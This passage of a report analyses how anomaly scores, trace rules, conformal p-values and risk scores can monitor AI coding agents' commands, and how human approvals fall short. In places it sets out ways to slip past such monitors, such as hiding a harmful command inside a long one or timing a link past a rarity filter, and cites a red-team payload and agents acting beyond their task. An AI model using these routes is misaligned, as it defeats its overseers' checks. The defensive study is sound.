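| Deployment | 152 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 190 |
| Backup | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Backups to a new address are again a sixth kind that has never occurred. With add-one smoothing, the probability of going from command *i* to command *j* is (count of *i* followed by *j* + 1) / (total for *i* + 6). The routine trace has three steps:

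- file edit to test: 1,351 / 1,806 = 0.748, or 0.42 bits
- test to commit: 2,001 / 5,006 = 0.400, or 1.32 bits
- commit to deployment: 171 / 3,006 = 0.057, or 4.14 bits

The average log-likelihood is −1.96 bits per step, so the anomaly score is 1.96. In the other order (edit, deploy, test, commit), the steps score 7.65, 0.36 and 1.32 bits, an average of 3.11. Averaging makes traces of different lengths comparable, but it also hides isolated unusual steps. The jump from edit to deployment would barely change the average of a trace with a hundred commands. Recording the highest single-step score alongside the average solves this with little extra computation.

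The eleventh backup's score depends on the step just before it. It scores 12.3 bits after a test run, 11.6 after a commit, 7.6 after a deployment and 4.0 after an ordinary backup. The last score is lower than the 4.4 bits for a usual backup after a deployment, a step the company has approved eight times. It is this low because the log has only ten examples of what follows a backup, so the one count added for each kind makes up a large part of the estimate, and not because the new address is any safer.

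One answer is to require a minimum amount of history. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) builds a chain from the tool calls of groups of agents and includes a state's transitions only if the agents visited that state at least 20 times. Under this rule, the company would have to discard the row for backups and could fall back on the frequency score of 13.3 bits.

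The chain is also limited because it uses only the current command to score the next one. If the agent reads a hostile web page, runs a test and then makes a backup, the backup gets the same score as if the agent had never read the page. A second-order chain uses the last two commands, but it needs a row for every pair. With six kinds of command, this increases the number of free probabilities from 30 to 180.

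*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether the longer memory is worth this. Its software, TraceToChain, clusters an agent's steps into states, estimates the transitions with add-one smoothing, and compares the two chains using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a closer fit to the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. In the company's case, a second-order chain would be preferable only if it raised the natural log-likelihood of the whole log by more than 150. The paper also tests whether pooling the counts from all traces is justified, and recommends splitting the traces if either test fails. The researchers fitted chains to half of the traces from seven controlled simulations and predicted the chance of success within a given number of steps. These predictions were within 5.3 percentage points of the results in the other half. This is weak evidence about detecting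 attacks, because the researchers were predicting whether agents finish their tasks, and they leave recorded traces from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

It is also unclear how predictable an agent's next command is. Vinay and Mangal argue that AnoMark, an earlier detector that applied Markov chains to command lines, becomes less effective in changing environments where transitions are harder to predict. An agent that fixes a different bug every hour seems to create such an environment.

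### Language models trained on command lines

A language model can use much more context than the last one or two commands. *LLM4Log* describes two ways to obtain an anomaly score from such a model. Training on normal logs teaches the model either to fill in hidden parts of a log or to predict what comes next. In either case, text that the model predicts badly counts as anomalous.

*Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* reports one of the largest attempts with shell commands. The researchers trained a model to fill in hidden pieces of 30 million command lines, a week's activity on about 100,000 machines. They then converted each new command into an embedding, compressed it to the directions in which most commands vary, and reconstructed it. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

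score = ‖*WᵀW f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*)‖²

Here *f*(*t*) is the embedding of command *t* and *W* performs the compression. The embedding of a command that varies in the usual ways changes little when it is compressed and reconstructed. A command that ran `masscan` to probe every port of a network address scored about 230, one of the ten highest scores among 10 million test commands.

Many harmless commands also scored high simply because they had long or odd arguments. These included an `mv` command to move a very large number of files with complicated names, and an `echo` command to print a long, meaningless string.

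As a remedy, the researchers added labels from a commercial intrusion detector. In one version, they scored a command by its similarity to the nearest known attack. They ignored neighbours labelled harmless, because the detector could have missed an attack. This method needs examples of attacks, which a company rarely has for its own agent.

Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, encountered the same problem with whole sessions. Working at the bank JPMorgan Chase, they trained a small language model on 1.15 million shell sessions from more than 15,000 users. Four outlier detectors scored each session's embedding, and the software averaged their scores. Sessions with more commands generally scored higher.

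Two of Liu and Buford's examples show how rough the ranking can be. In one, a user started a temporary web server on a folder of database backups and then downloaded from it, which the researchers considered possible data theft. That session scored 1.89 standard deviations above the average, while one that wiped disks before an installation and changed the machines' start-up settings scored 3.13. Most sessions had no reliable labels, so the researchers couldn't report a detection rate for this method.

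Dividing the score by the length of the command stops long harmless commands from scoring too high, but it lets an attacker hide a harmful command inside a long one. Suppose a harmless command has 200 pieces that score 2 bits each, and a harmful one has 10 pieces that score 8 bits each. The harmless command has the higher total, 400 to 80, but the harmful one has the higher average, 8 to 2. If the attacker places those 10 pieces inside the long command, the average is only 2.3. Momeni and colleagues found a similar effect with embeddings. Two commands that gave an outsider control of a shell shared a telltale fragment, but most of the embedding models they tried separated the two because the fragment had little influence on the embedding of the longer command.

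It may help to compare a long `mv` command only with other `mv` commands, and to score the least predictable stretch of a command as well as the whole. Neither fully solves the problem, since a rare program has few earlier commands to compare with.

Results from newer systems don't settle whether such scores can serve as the primary detector. Yang and Harris (2025), in *LogLLaMA*, trained Meta's LLaMA 2 model to generate the next message in normal system logs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to identify anomalies. They report better results than earlier methods on three standard datasets. However, system logs are more repetitive than commands because fixed lines of code write most of the messages. *SENTINEL*, which analyses commands, includes a reconstruction score similar to the one above. Removing it changed classification performance by only 0.4% to 0.6%, and the researchers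 use it to help sort cases rather than as the primary detector.

### Recovering rules from the structure of traces

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that evaluates the order of commands by working out which tools depend on which and deriving rules for when each path is appropriate, instead of estimating how probable each step is. The system, TraceAegis, needs only the tool calls and responses that pass through a gateway, not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

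The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, uses a tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. Each tool provisionally takes the earliest position where it has appeared in any normal trace. Suppose one patient's trace runs keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry, and another's has the two departments in the opposite order. Both departments have appeared third, so they go on the third level. The software treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. When a tool moves up, TraceAegis checks every other trace that contains the tool and adjusts those levels too.

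It then cuts the traces into execution units, each of which follows one path down the levels. The first patient's trace becomes two units, one going from keywords to recommendation to orthopaedics and the other from keywords to recommendation to psychiatry. The order of the departments no longer matters, and a visit to three departments doesn't need its own pattern.

Next, a language model reads each unit and writes a rule for it, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules whose units contain the same tools in the same order. If a patient with arm pain also went to orthopaedics, the merged rule becomes "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". The instructions for this step are to keep conditions that appear in most examples and drop outliers, so a rare but legitimate reason for visiting a department can disappear from the rule, just as ten backups can fall outside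 every cluster.

A new trace is divided into units in the same way and then checked twice. The structural check flags the trace if any unit has not appeared before. If the trace passes, a language model performs the semantic check by comparing the conditions in the trace's units with those in the rules. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace would pass the first check and fail the second.

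The semantic check may be too lenient to catch the eleventh backup. Under its instructions, two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, even if there are extra items. If the rule for a backup lists "orders database" and "company storage", a command with "orders database" and "outside address" could match on the first item alone. A company that cares about destinations would have to require the destination itself to match.

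Liu and colleagues tested the system on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchasing requests. For each, they collected 1,300 benign traces and created 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unseen, malicious sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

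The table gives F1 scores for each language model working alone and for the same model inside TraceAegis. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

| Model | Hospital, alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
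| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved all five models, but they are now more than a year old, and a stronger model might gain less from it. False alarms varied more than the F1 values suggest. The published figures imply about 300 benign traces in each test. The system flagged roughly 108 of the benign hospital traces (36%) with Gemma, and about three of the benign purchasing traces (1%) with Gemini. Half of the test traces were abnormal, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where abnormal traces are rarer.

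In purchasing, the system caught all 150 unseen sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model. The hospital had no such gap, and the system caught at least 137 of each type there, possibly because a language model can easily detect a mismatch between back pain and psychiatry, while the correct division for a "supplier audit service" depends on how the company is organised.

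The researchers also removed each main component in turn. With GPT-OSS, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.499 without the hierarchy and to 0.892 without the behavioural rules. With DeepSeek, it fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the hierarchy and to 0.908 without the rules. Dividing the traces properly therefore seems to matter more than the rules written afterwards. In one example without the hierarchy, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule and left out the oncology visit.

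The last test was at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent works in five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. In one attack, the red team hid a payload in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before the stage that verifies findings at runtime. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such path anomalies, or 94.3%. This is a detection rate, although the paper calls it accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how many normal traces the system flagged in that test.

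All three agents follow a mostly fixed workflow, but a coding agent often doesn't. If some of its sessions begin with a file edit, others with a test and others with a version-control command, the algorithm puts all three tools on the same level. If a deployment has ever come between two of them, the algorithm moves it to that level too. Each unit then contains a single tool, and the structural check only verifies that the agent has used that tool before. It would miss the deployment straight after an edit, which the Markov chain scored at 7.65 bits. Zavrak also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a company with many different agents would have to create templates for each one.

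### Putting unlike scores on one scale

A frequency score of 13.3 bits, a distance of 0.3 and a failed structural check have no common unit, but the software can compare them by estimating how unusual each would be among approved commands.

To do this, the company sets aside some approved commands that played no part in building the baseline, and scores them in the usual way. If *n* is the number of these held-out commands and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the new one, the new command receives

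*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) applies the idea to outlier detection, except that low scores there indicate an outlier. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the method works with any detector that produces a score.

Suppose the company builds its baseline from the 10,000 commands and holds out the next 999, which include 19 deployments and one ordinary backup. No held-out command has a frequency score as high as the eleventh backup's, so its p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. An ordinary backup ties with the one in the held-out set and gets 0.002. A deployment gets 0.021, and a test run gets 1. The same calculation works for distances. If 49 held-out commands are at least as far from their neighbours as the new backup, its p-value for distance is 0.05.

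Even a yes-or-no check can be converted to a p-value, as long as the company compares whole traces with whole traces. If 32 of 999 held-out traces fail TraceAegis's checks, a new trace that fails gets a p-value of (32 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.033.

The formula depends on exchangeability, which means that the scores of the held-out commands and a new normal command are equally likely to fall in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take each of the *n* + 1 ranks, so its chance of landing among the top ten of 1,000 is at most 1%. If the company flags every command with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it will flag no more than 1% of normal commands on average. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in designing new molecules, also requires that nobody use the held-out data to train the scoring function. A baseline that already contains those commands would give them unduly low scores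 and make new ones look stranger than they are.

An agent's commands aren't fully exchangeable, because a commit tends to follow a test and a new project can change the whole mix of commands within a day. Holding out entire sessions and ranking session scores deals with the dependence between commands, if the sessions are reasonably independent, but a change in the mix requires fresh held-out data.

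The p-values also share one held-out set, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this makes them depend on each other. If the held-out scores are unusually low, every new command looks more unusual than it should. The 1% is an average over many possible held-out sets, so a company with a low-scoring set could see too many alarms until it replaces the set.

Attacks among the held-out commands have the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination usually makes the p-values conservative, meaning too large. If someone had mistakenly approved five harmful commands with very high scores, the eleventh backup's p-value would rise from 0.001 to 0.006. At a threshold of 0.005, the software would no longer flag the backup.

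Ranking doesn't solve the problem for rare routines either. At a threshold of 0.01, the company would flag every ordinary backup along with the suspicious one, since 0.002 and 0.001 are both below it. If it ranked the new backup only against other backups, with ten of them held out, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09, so the new backup could never be flagged, however strange its address. Reaching 0.01 would take at least 99 held-out backups, almost ten times as many as the company has ever made.

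Using several scores at once increases the number of held-out cases needed. If the software flags a command whenever any of four p-values is 0.01 or less, the false-positive rate could reach 4%. Lowering each threshold to 0.0025 restores the 1% limit but requires at least 399 held-out cases for each score.

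## Why an unusual command is not always a dangerous one

An anomaly score measures how unusual a command is, not how much damage it could do. Rarity and harm often coincide, because few agents routinely delete live databases, but some rare commands are harmless and some common ones are harmful. The company's agent could produce all four combinations of rarity and harm, shown here with their frequency scores.

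| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Running the tests (1.0 bit) | Pushing code that contains a live password (1.7 bits) |
| Rare | Using a new code formatter for the first time (13.3 bits) | Deleting the live customer database for the first time (13.3 bits) |

The scores distinguish between the table's rows but not between its columns. The push scores lower than an ordinary deployment to staging. If the company lowered its threshold far enough to catch the push, it would also flag half of its 10,000 approved commands. The eleventh backup belongs in the bottom row, and its column depends on who owns the new address.

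Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, object that researchers took Denning's assumptions about how malicious behaviour differs from normal use on a single computer and applied them almost unchanged to networks. Applying them to agents is a similar leap. Agents do many harmless things for the first time, so novelty is probably weaker evidence of an attack than it was for an office worker with fixed habits.

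In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue that a safe-or-unsafe label confuses whether an action is harmful in itself with whether it suits the user's context. Deleting a database is destructive, but it is the right command if the user has just asked the agent to remove an old test copy. Their guard model therefore chooses between executing a command, asking the user and refusing. An action unlike anything approved before is less likely to be what the user wants, so a baseline gives some evidence about context, but it gives almost none about harm.

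### Adding points or estimating the loss

The simplest way to build a risk score is to add up points from several checks, some for rarity and some for potential harm. Suppose the company gives a command 3 points if its program, template or address is missing from the baseline. It adds 2 points if the command sends data outside the company, 2 if it handles customer data, and 2 if nobody can undo its effects. A person must review any command with more than 4 points before it runs. The eleventh backup gets all 9 points, while an ordinary backup gets 2.

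*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to rate skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. A language model gives each skill a mark from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and a formula combines the marks:

score = (2*I* + 1.5*D* + 1.5*R* + 2*B* + 2*C*) / 2.7

*I* is the risk that the skill hijacks the agent's instructions, *D* is the sensitivity of the data, *R* is the irreversibility of its actions, *B* is how far the harm could spread, and *C* is how much worse it could get when the agent combines the skill with others. The result ranges from 0 to 10, and a skill that scores 7 or more counts as malicious.

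The paper gives sensitivity and irreversibility less weight because they make an attack worse but don't amount to an attack by themselves. That seems to be a reason to multiply by them rather than give them fewer points. Because the points are added, the highest irreversibility rating adds 1.7 points to any skill's score, even if the skill can't access anything worth destroying.

Multiplication leads to the other method, which is to estimate the expected loss:

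expected loss = *p* × *S* × *u*

*p* is the probability that the command is harmful, *S* is the loss if the company could recover nothing, and *u* is the share of that loss that it cannot recover. The sensitivity of the target affects *S*, and reversibility affects *u*. Suppose the eleventh backup has a 5% chance of going to an attacker, a leak of the orders database would cost $500,000, and nobody can recall the data, so *u* is 1. The expected loss is 0.05 × $500,000 × 1, or $25,000. If the company could usually delete the copy before anyone read it, *u* might be 0.1, which would reduce the expected loss to $2,500.

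This method can also help set the threshold, because a review is worth its cost only if it prevents a larger expected loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which estimates insurable losses from agents' traces, calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewer's time by the labour cost of that occupation and an overhead factor. Six minutes at $80 an hour with a factor of 1.25 comes to $10. The company should then hold every command with an expected loss above $10 if reviewers always recognise harmful commands, or above $20 if they recognise only half.

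The two methods agree on both backups but disagree on two other commands. All the figures are invented.

| Command | Points | By points | Probability of harm | Loss that nobody can recover | Expected loss | By expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup | 2 | Run | 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $5 | Run |
| Eleventh backup | 9 | Hold | 1 in 20 | $500,000 | $25,000 | Hold |
| First deletion of a scratch database filled with made-up data | 5 | Hold | 1 in 10 | $40 | $4 | Run |
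| Routine push to a public code repository | 4 | Run | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | Hold |

A score that adds up points gives a deletion 3 points for being new and 2 for being irreversible, even if a mistake would lose only half an hour's work. It gives a code push no points for novelty if the agent pushes code every day, although one push containing a password could be expensive. Each property adds the same number of points however large or small the possible loss is. Multiplying by the size of the loss instead makes the score close to zero when the loss is close to zero.

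The company could still add its points and get the second ranking if the points were logarithms. For the eleventh backup, log10(0.05) is about −1.3 and log10(500,000) is about 5.7. Their sum is about 4.4, which is the logarithm of $25,000. The problem therefore comes from picking points without asking what each one represents, rather than from adding them.

A weakness of expected loss is that *p* is usually a guess, because an anomaly score doesn't supply it. The eleventh backup's p-value of 0.001 measures how rare such a score is among normal commands, not how likely the backup is to be an attack. To estimate that likelihood from the p-value, the company would need to know how often commands this unusual had proved harmful, and it may have no harmful examples.

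The size of a loss is somewhat easier to estimate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* collects 31 public events as reference points, including the $575 million settlement over the credit agency Equifax's 2017 data breach. It suggests that a coding agent's failure could plausibly cost a large company tens of thousands of dollars in recovery and downtime. But none of the events is an insurance claim about an AI agent, and the paper does not use them to estimate how often losses occur.

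A rough guess at the probability of harm is sometimes good enough. The eleventh backup would fall below the $10 threshold only if that probability were less than 1 in 50,000, and it is hard to be that confident that an unknown address is safe. The decision about the push is much less clear, since it would change if the true probability were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### How grith counts rarity

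The grith tool described above, which holds `sudo bash` for review, adds points and includes a small baseline. It supervises programs on Linux and checks individual operations, such as reading a file, starting a process or opening a network connection, so one command can lead to many checks. grith's *Filter overview* lists 18 checks, which the company calls filters. Some use only the form of the operation, others search its arguments for things like passwords, and the rest use the session's history.

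According to grith's *Composite scoring*, the tool adds up the points without weights or a maximum. It allows an operation scoring 3.0 or less, queues one above 3.0 and up to 8.0 for human review, and denies anything above 8.0. Three filters can subtract points for something they recognise as safe. A plain web request to GitHub gets 0.5 for the type of operation and loses 2.0 for the trusted destination, for a total of −1.5.

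One of the 18 filters measures how rare an operation is. According to grith's *14. Behavioural anomaly*, the filter sorts operations into categories and compares each new one with earlier operations in the same session.

| Share of the session's earlier operations in this category | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Under 2% | 2.0 |
| Under 5% | 1.0 |

The filter gives no points until the session has 200 operations, and it keeps only the most recent 1,000. The tool discards this history when the session ends, so every session begins with a cold start, a period with too little history for comparison. This baseline is much narrower than the company's log of 10,000 approved commands. It can show that an operation is new to the current session, but not that it is new to the agent.

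Rarity alone cannot take an operation past the first bound, because it adds at most 3.0 points and the tool allows a total of exactly 3.0. It also has little effect in practice. The filter gives points to only five categories: changes of file ownership, changes to the file system such as attaching a disk, access to another program's process, changes to the boundaries that isolate programs, and D-Bus calls, which are messages between programs. grith's *1. Operation risk scoring* shows that the first four already get 5.0 points for their type, as do D-Bus calls that the tool doesn't recognise. Those 5.0 points are enough to queue the operation, and it stays in the queue even if rarity adds 3.0 more, because the total is then exactly 8.0.

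Rarity can still affect the decision when other filters add points. If the session also has an unusually high volume of such operations, worth 1.0 point, the total is 9.0 and the tool denies the operation. Without rarity, the total would be 6.0 and the tool would leave the decision to a person. So with the default settings, the baseline mostly turns some reviews into refusals, and rarely alerts a person to something they would otherwise have missed.

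The filter used to cover far more operations. Its developers had listed the ordinary ones it should ignore, but they forgot file links. The first link in a session counted as new and got 3.0 points. A link now gets another 0.5 for its type, and if that was also true then, the total of 3.5 was just enough to put it in the queue. Installing packages with `npm install` ends with a burst of links, so people had to answer prompts about a normal part of installation. The developers then changed the list to name the categories the filter should cover, and it now ignores all others.

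grith argues that this change lost nothing useful. The old rule gave points to the first link and stopped by about the seventh, so an attacker only had to make the harmful link the eighth. The exact number depends on the size of the history, since 5% of 200 operations is 10 and 5% of 1,000 is 50, but an attacker who can create harmless links could reach either. The tool now judges a link by the file it points to and the place where it appears. In other words, the developers replaced a question about novelty with one about harm.

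The eleventh backup would probably end up in the queue because it sends data to an unknown destination, not because of the baseline. If the agent uploads it with an ordinary web request, the tool gives 1.0 point for sending data and 3.5 for the unknown destination, a total of 4.5. The tool gives network connections no points for rarity. If it did not know the company's storage address, the ten earlier backups would have scored the same and kept raising prompts until somebody saved an approval for that address.

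All of this comes from the tool's maker. The documentation describes the arithmetic in detail but gives no measurements of how many attacks the tool catches or how often it interrupts harmless work.

### Explaining and tuning a total

Combined scores are hard to tune because numbers that look sensible individually can produce an unreasonable total. grith's *Meta-rules* describes one such failure. The developers had lowered the points for file names that only weakly suggest a secret, and a separate rule subtracted another 1.5 when such a name was the only evidence. Together, the two reductions gave a read of `secrets.yaml` a score of 2.80, low enough for an agent to read the file without triggering a prompt. Such a file can hold the passwords for a cluster of servers. The developers fixed this by deleting the overlapping rules instead of adjusting another number.

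Double counting causes the opposite error. In one of grith's examples, a program tries to send an access key for Amazon's cloud service to an unfamiliar server. One filter adds 5.0 points for finding the key in the operation's arguments, and another adds 5.0 for finding it in outgoing data. With 1.0 for the type of request, the total is 11.0, so the tool denies the request. Refusing is surely right here, but ten of the points come from the same key. If the key were counted once, the total would be 6.0 and the request would go to a person.

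*AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) ranks a company's computer systems by their importance for security and limits this kind of inflation. Each repeated finding of misconfiguration raises a system's score by less than the last, up to a limit. An AI model can adjust a finding's severity based on context but cannot set the final score.

grith's *Tuning scoring thresholds* warns that raising the first threshold to stop prompts about one operation that scores 6.0 will also allow every other operation that scores between 3.0 and 6.0. It recommends storing an approval for that one operation instead.

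Defenders of combined scores reply that the tool can show what each check contributed. For a request to a known malicious site, for example, the command `grith proxy test` lists 0.5 for the type of request, 3.5 for an unknown destination and 4.0 for the site's reputation, a total of 8.0. A reviewer can see that the destination is the problem, and a developer can see which filter to correct.

This reply is convincing about explanation, with some gaps. In one example, the listed filters add up to 7.5 but the total is 10.0, because a rule about their combination added 2.5 and isn't listed. The tool also stops checking if the total is above 8.0 at the end of a phase, so its list can omit later evidence. The reply is weaker on tuning. A list shows that an unknown destination adds 3.5 points, but not why it should add 3.5 rather than 2.5. Somebody has to settle that by trying different values on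 recorded attacks and harmless work.

An expected loss is easier to debate than a score of 3.5 points, because a manager can dispute the 5% chance or the $500,000 loss it is based on. But it can also look more precise than the guesses used to calculate it.

### A language model that reads only the outliers

A company can instead use a language model to assess harm and use the anomaly score only to select the model's input. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works this way. Google unveiled it in April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*), and it was in private preview in September.

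Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system with three layers. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the records of all sessions and flag unusual ones. A language model then reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. A third layer can examine individual tool calls. The system covers only agents that are built with Google's development kit and run on its platform, and the customer must switch it on for them.

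Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Each call is routine, but the number of calls makes the session an outlier. The language model classifies the session as systematic copying of the catalogue, a finding of critical severity with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

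Google Cloud defines a finding's confidence score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. This isn't the likelihood of harm, so if the 95% is this score, an employee doing a legitimate stock count could produce it too. Severity is closer to the size of the loss. A customer's software can compare both numbers with thresholds and block the agent's later tool calls. Because the analysis runs outside the live session, the software could stop a twelfth backup to the strange address, but the eleventh would probably have been sent already.

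Having the language model read only the sessions that the statistical layer flags keeps costs down, but the model never sees a harmful session that the first layer leaves out. The overview gives no detection rate for any layer, but if the first layer flags 60% of harmful sessions and the model recognises 90% of those, the system detects 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. A perfect model would raise this only to 60%. The system could miss the push with a password in it, because a normal session with one bad line in a commit may have no unusual statistics. Google says it is working on detectors that customers can define with plain language and fixed rules, which could help if they run on every session and not just on the outliers.

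Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) offer some evidence in *From Noise to Signal* about what language models can add. In August 2026, they compared three models with Wazuh, which applies fixed rules to security logs, and OpenSearch's anomaly detector, which looks for statistical changes. They recorded login activity and simulated attacks on a small test network, and condensed hundreds of events into 75 scenarios. They rated each from 0 to 5 for suspiciousness and counted 2 or more as anomalous, which gave 51 anomalous scenarios, 20 of them borderline, and 24 normal ones.

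| Detector | Anomalous scenarios caught (of 51) | Borderline ones caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-OSS did badly mainly because it gave answers in the required format for only 22 scenarios, 21 of which it classified correctly. It gave 29 valid answers in each of two repeat runs. A monitoring system needs a rule for handling commands when the model's answer is unusable. If it lets those commands through, it will miss any attacks among them because of formatting errors.

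The results suggest that a statistical first pass could lose many of the scenarios a language model would catch. If OpenSearch had chosen the scenarios for Llama to read, the pair could have caught at most 13 of the 51, while Llama caught 45 by reading all of them. Google's first layer may be much better than OpenSearch was in this test, but the second layer still can't catch what the first doesn't pass on. However, Llama took 1.86 seconds per scenario, so reading 10,000 descriptions of similar length one after another would take about five hours.

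The comparison probably favours the language models. Wazuh and OpenSearch processed the recorded events, while the models received short descriptions in which Henshaw and Karmakar had already grouped the events and identified the pattern, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. The models' instructions also contained the rating scale and seven signs of suspicious behaviour, and the researchers didn't test the models without them. Llama raised two false alarms in only 24 normal scenarios, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. However, all three models are small and at least a year old, so a newer one might do better.

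The instructions would also need rewriting before a model could judge an agent's commands, because three of the seven signs can be normal for an agent: activity without breaks for sleep, very regular timing, and actions too fast for a human.

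## What a record of approved actions can vouch for

Every score so far compares a new command with earlier commands that somebody approved, so its value depends on what those approvals mean. A log can blur four properties of a command:

- *Approved* means that a person, a saved rule or a program allowed it to run.
- *Authorised* means that someone with the right to decide wanted this action for this task.
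- *Normal* means that it resembles what the agent usually does.
- *Safe* means that it does no harm the company would object to.

The company's agent could run three commands that combine these properties in different ways.

| Command | Approved | Authorised | Normal | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleventh backup, which a developer accepts as the day's sixtieth prompt without reading the address | Yes | Only if the developer wanted to send data there and has the right to | No | Only if the company owns the address |
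| `dropdb old-test`, which the developer accepts after asking the agent to remove an old test database | Yes | Yes, for this database and this task | No | Yes, if nobody else still uses the database |
| `python3 tidy.py`, which runs daily under a rule that allows all Python commands | By the rule only | Only if the rule's author meant to cover what the script does | Yes | Depends on what the script contains today |

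The logged source of each decision would show that nobody looked at `python3 tidy.py` before it ran. The entries for the backup and the deletion look alike, though, because the user accepted both. The time each command waited for permission might help a little in judging whether the user read it, since nobody can read a long command in half a second, but someone who knows the command well can also answer quickly.

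Authorisation is the hardest of the four to find in a log because it depends on the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) separates it from personal preference. Booking a ride to the airport requires a payment, for example, but the user may still want the agent to ask before paying. A permission can also cover more than the user asked for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too.

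Completing a task doesn't show that everything the agent did was related to it, either. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that records what an agent's processes do on a machine, and reports unrelated activity in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier account of auto mode put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 concerned a harmful command. Anthropic also says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests. Their lower rejection rate for prompts is only weak evidence that they skip reading them, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run tests does.

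A better test is to show people a command they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

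If real users behaved like these testers, their approval would be almost no evidence that a command is safe. They would approve about 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of all commands. If ten out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, users would approve about 9,700 commands, including about nine of the dangerous ones. Dangerous commands would make up 0.09% of the approved commands, compared with 0.10% of all commands.

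Real users may do better than the testers, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing people with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People were more discerning in Yan's study, where 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven actions and about 94% of the required ones. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, yet about a fifth of the actions they approved were outside the task. Approving the lounge pass seems to authorise that one purchase, but a baseline would also count the approval in favour of the next lounge pass.

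The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Many of the rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Citing an earlier Anthropic study, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy. As users gain experience, their logs probably contain a smaller share of commands that someone saw before they ran.

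### The argument for approvals as a standard

The argument for treating past approvals as a standard has three premises:

1. People read and understand the commands they approve.
2. A decision made in one context also applies to similar commands in another.
3. The record contains no attacks or other harmful commands.

If all three are true, a new command that closely resembles those in the record is probably harmless and acceptable to the user.

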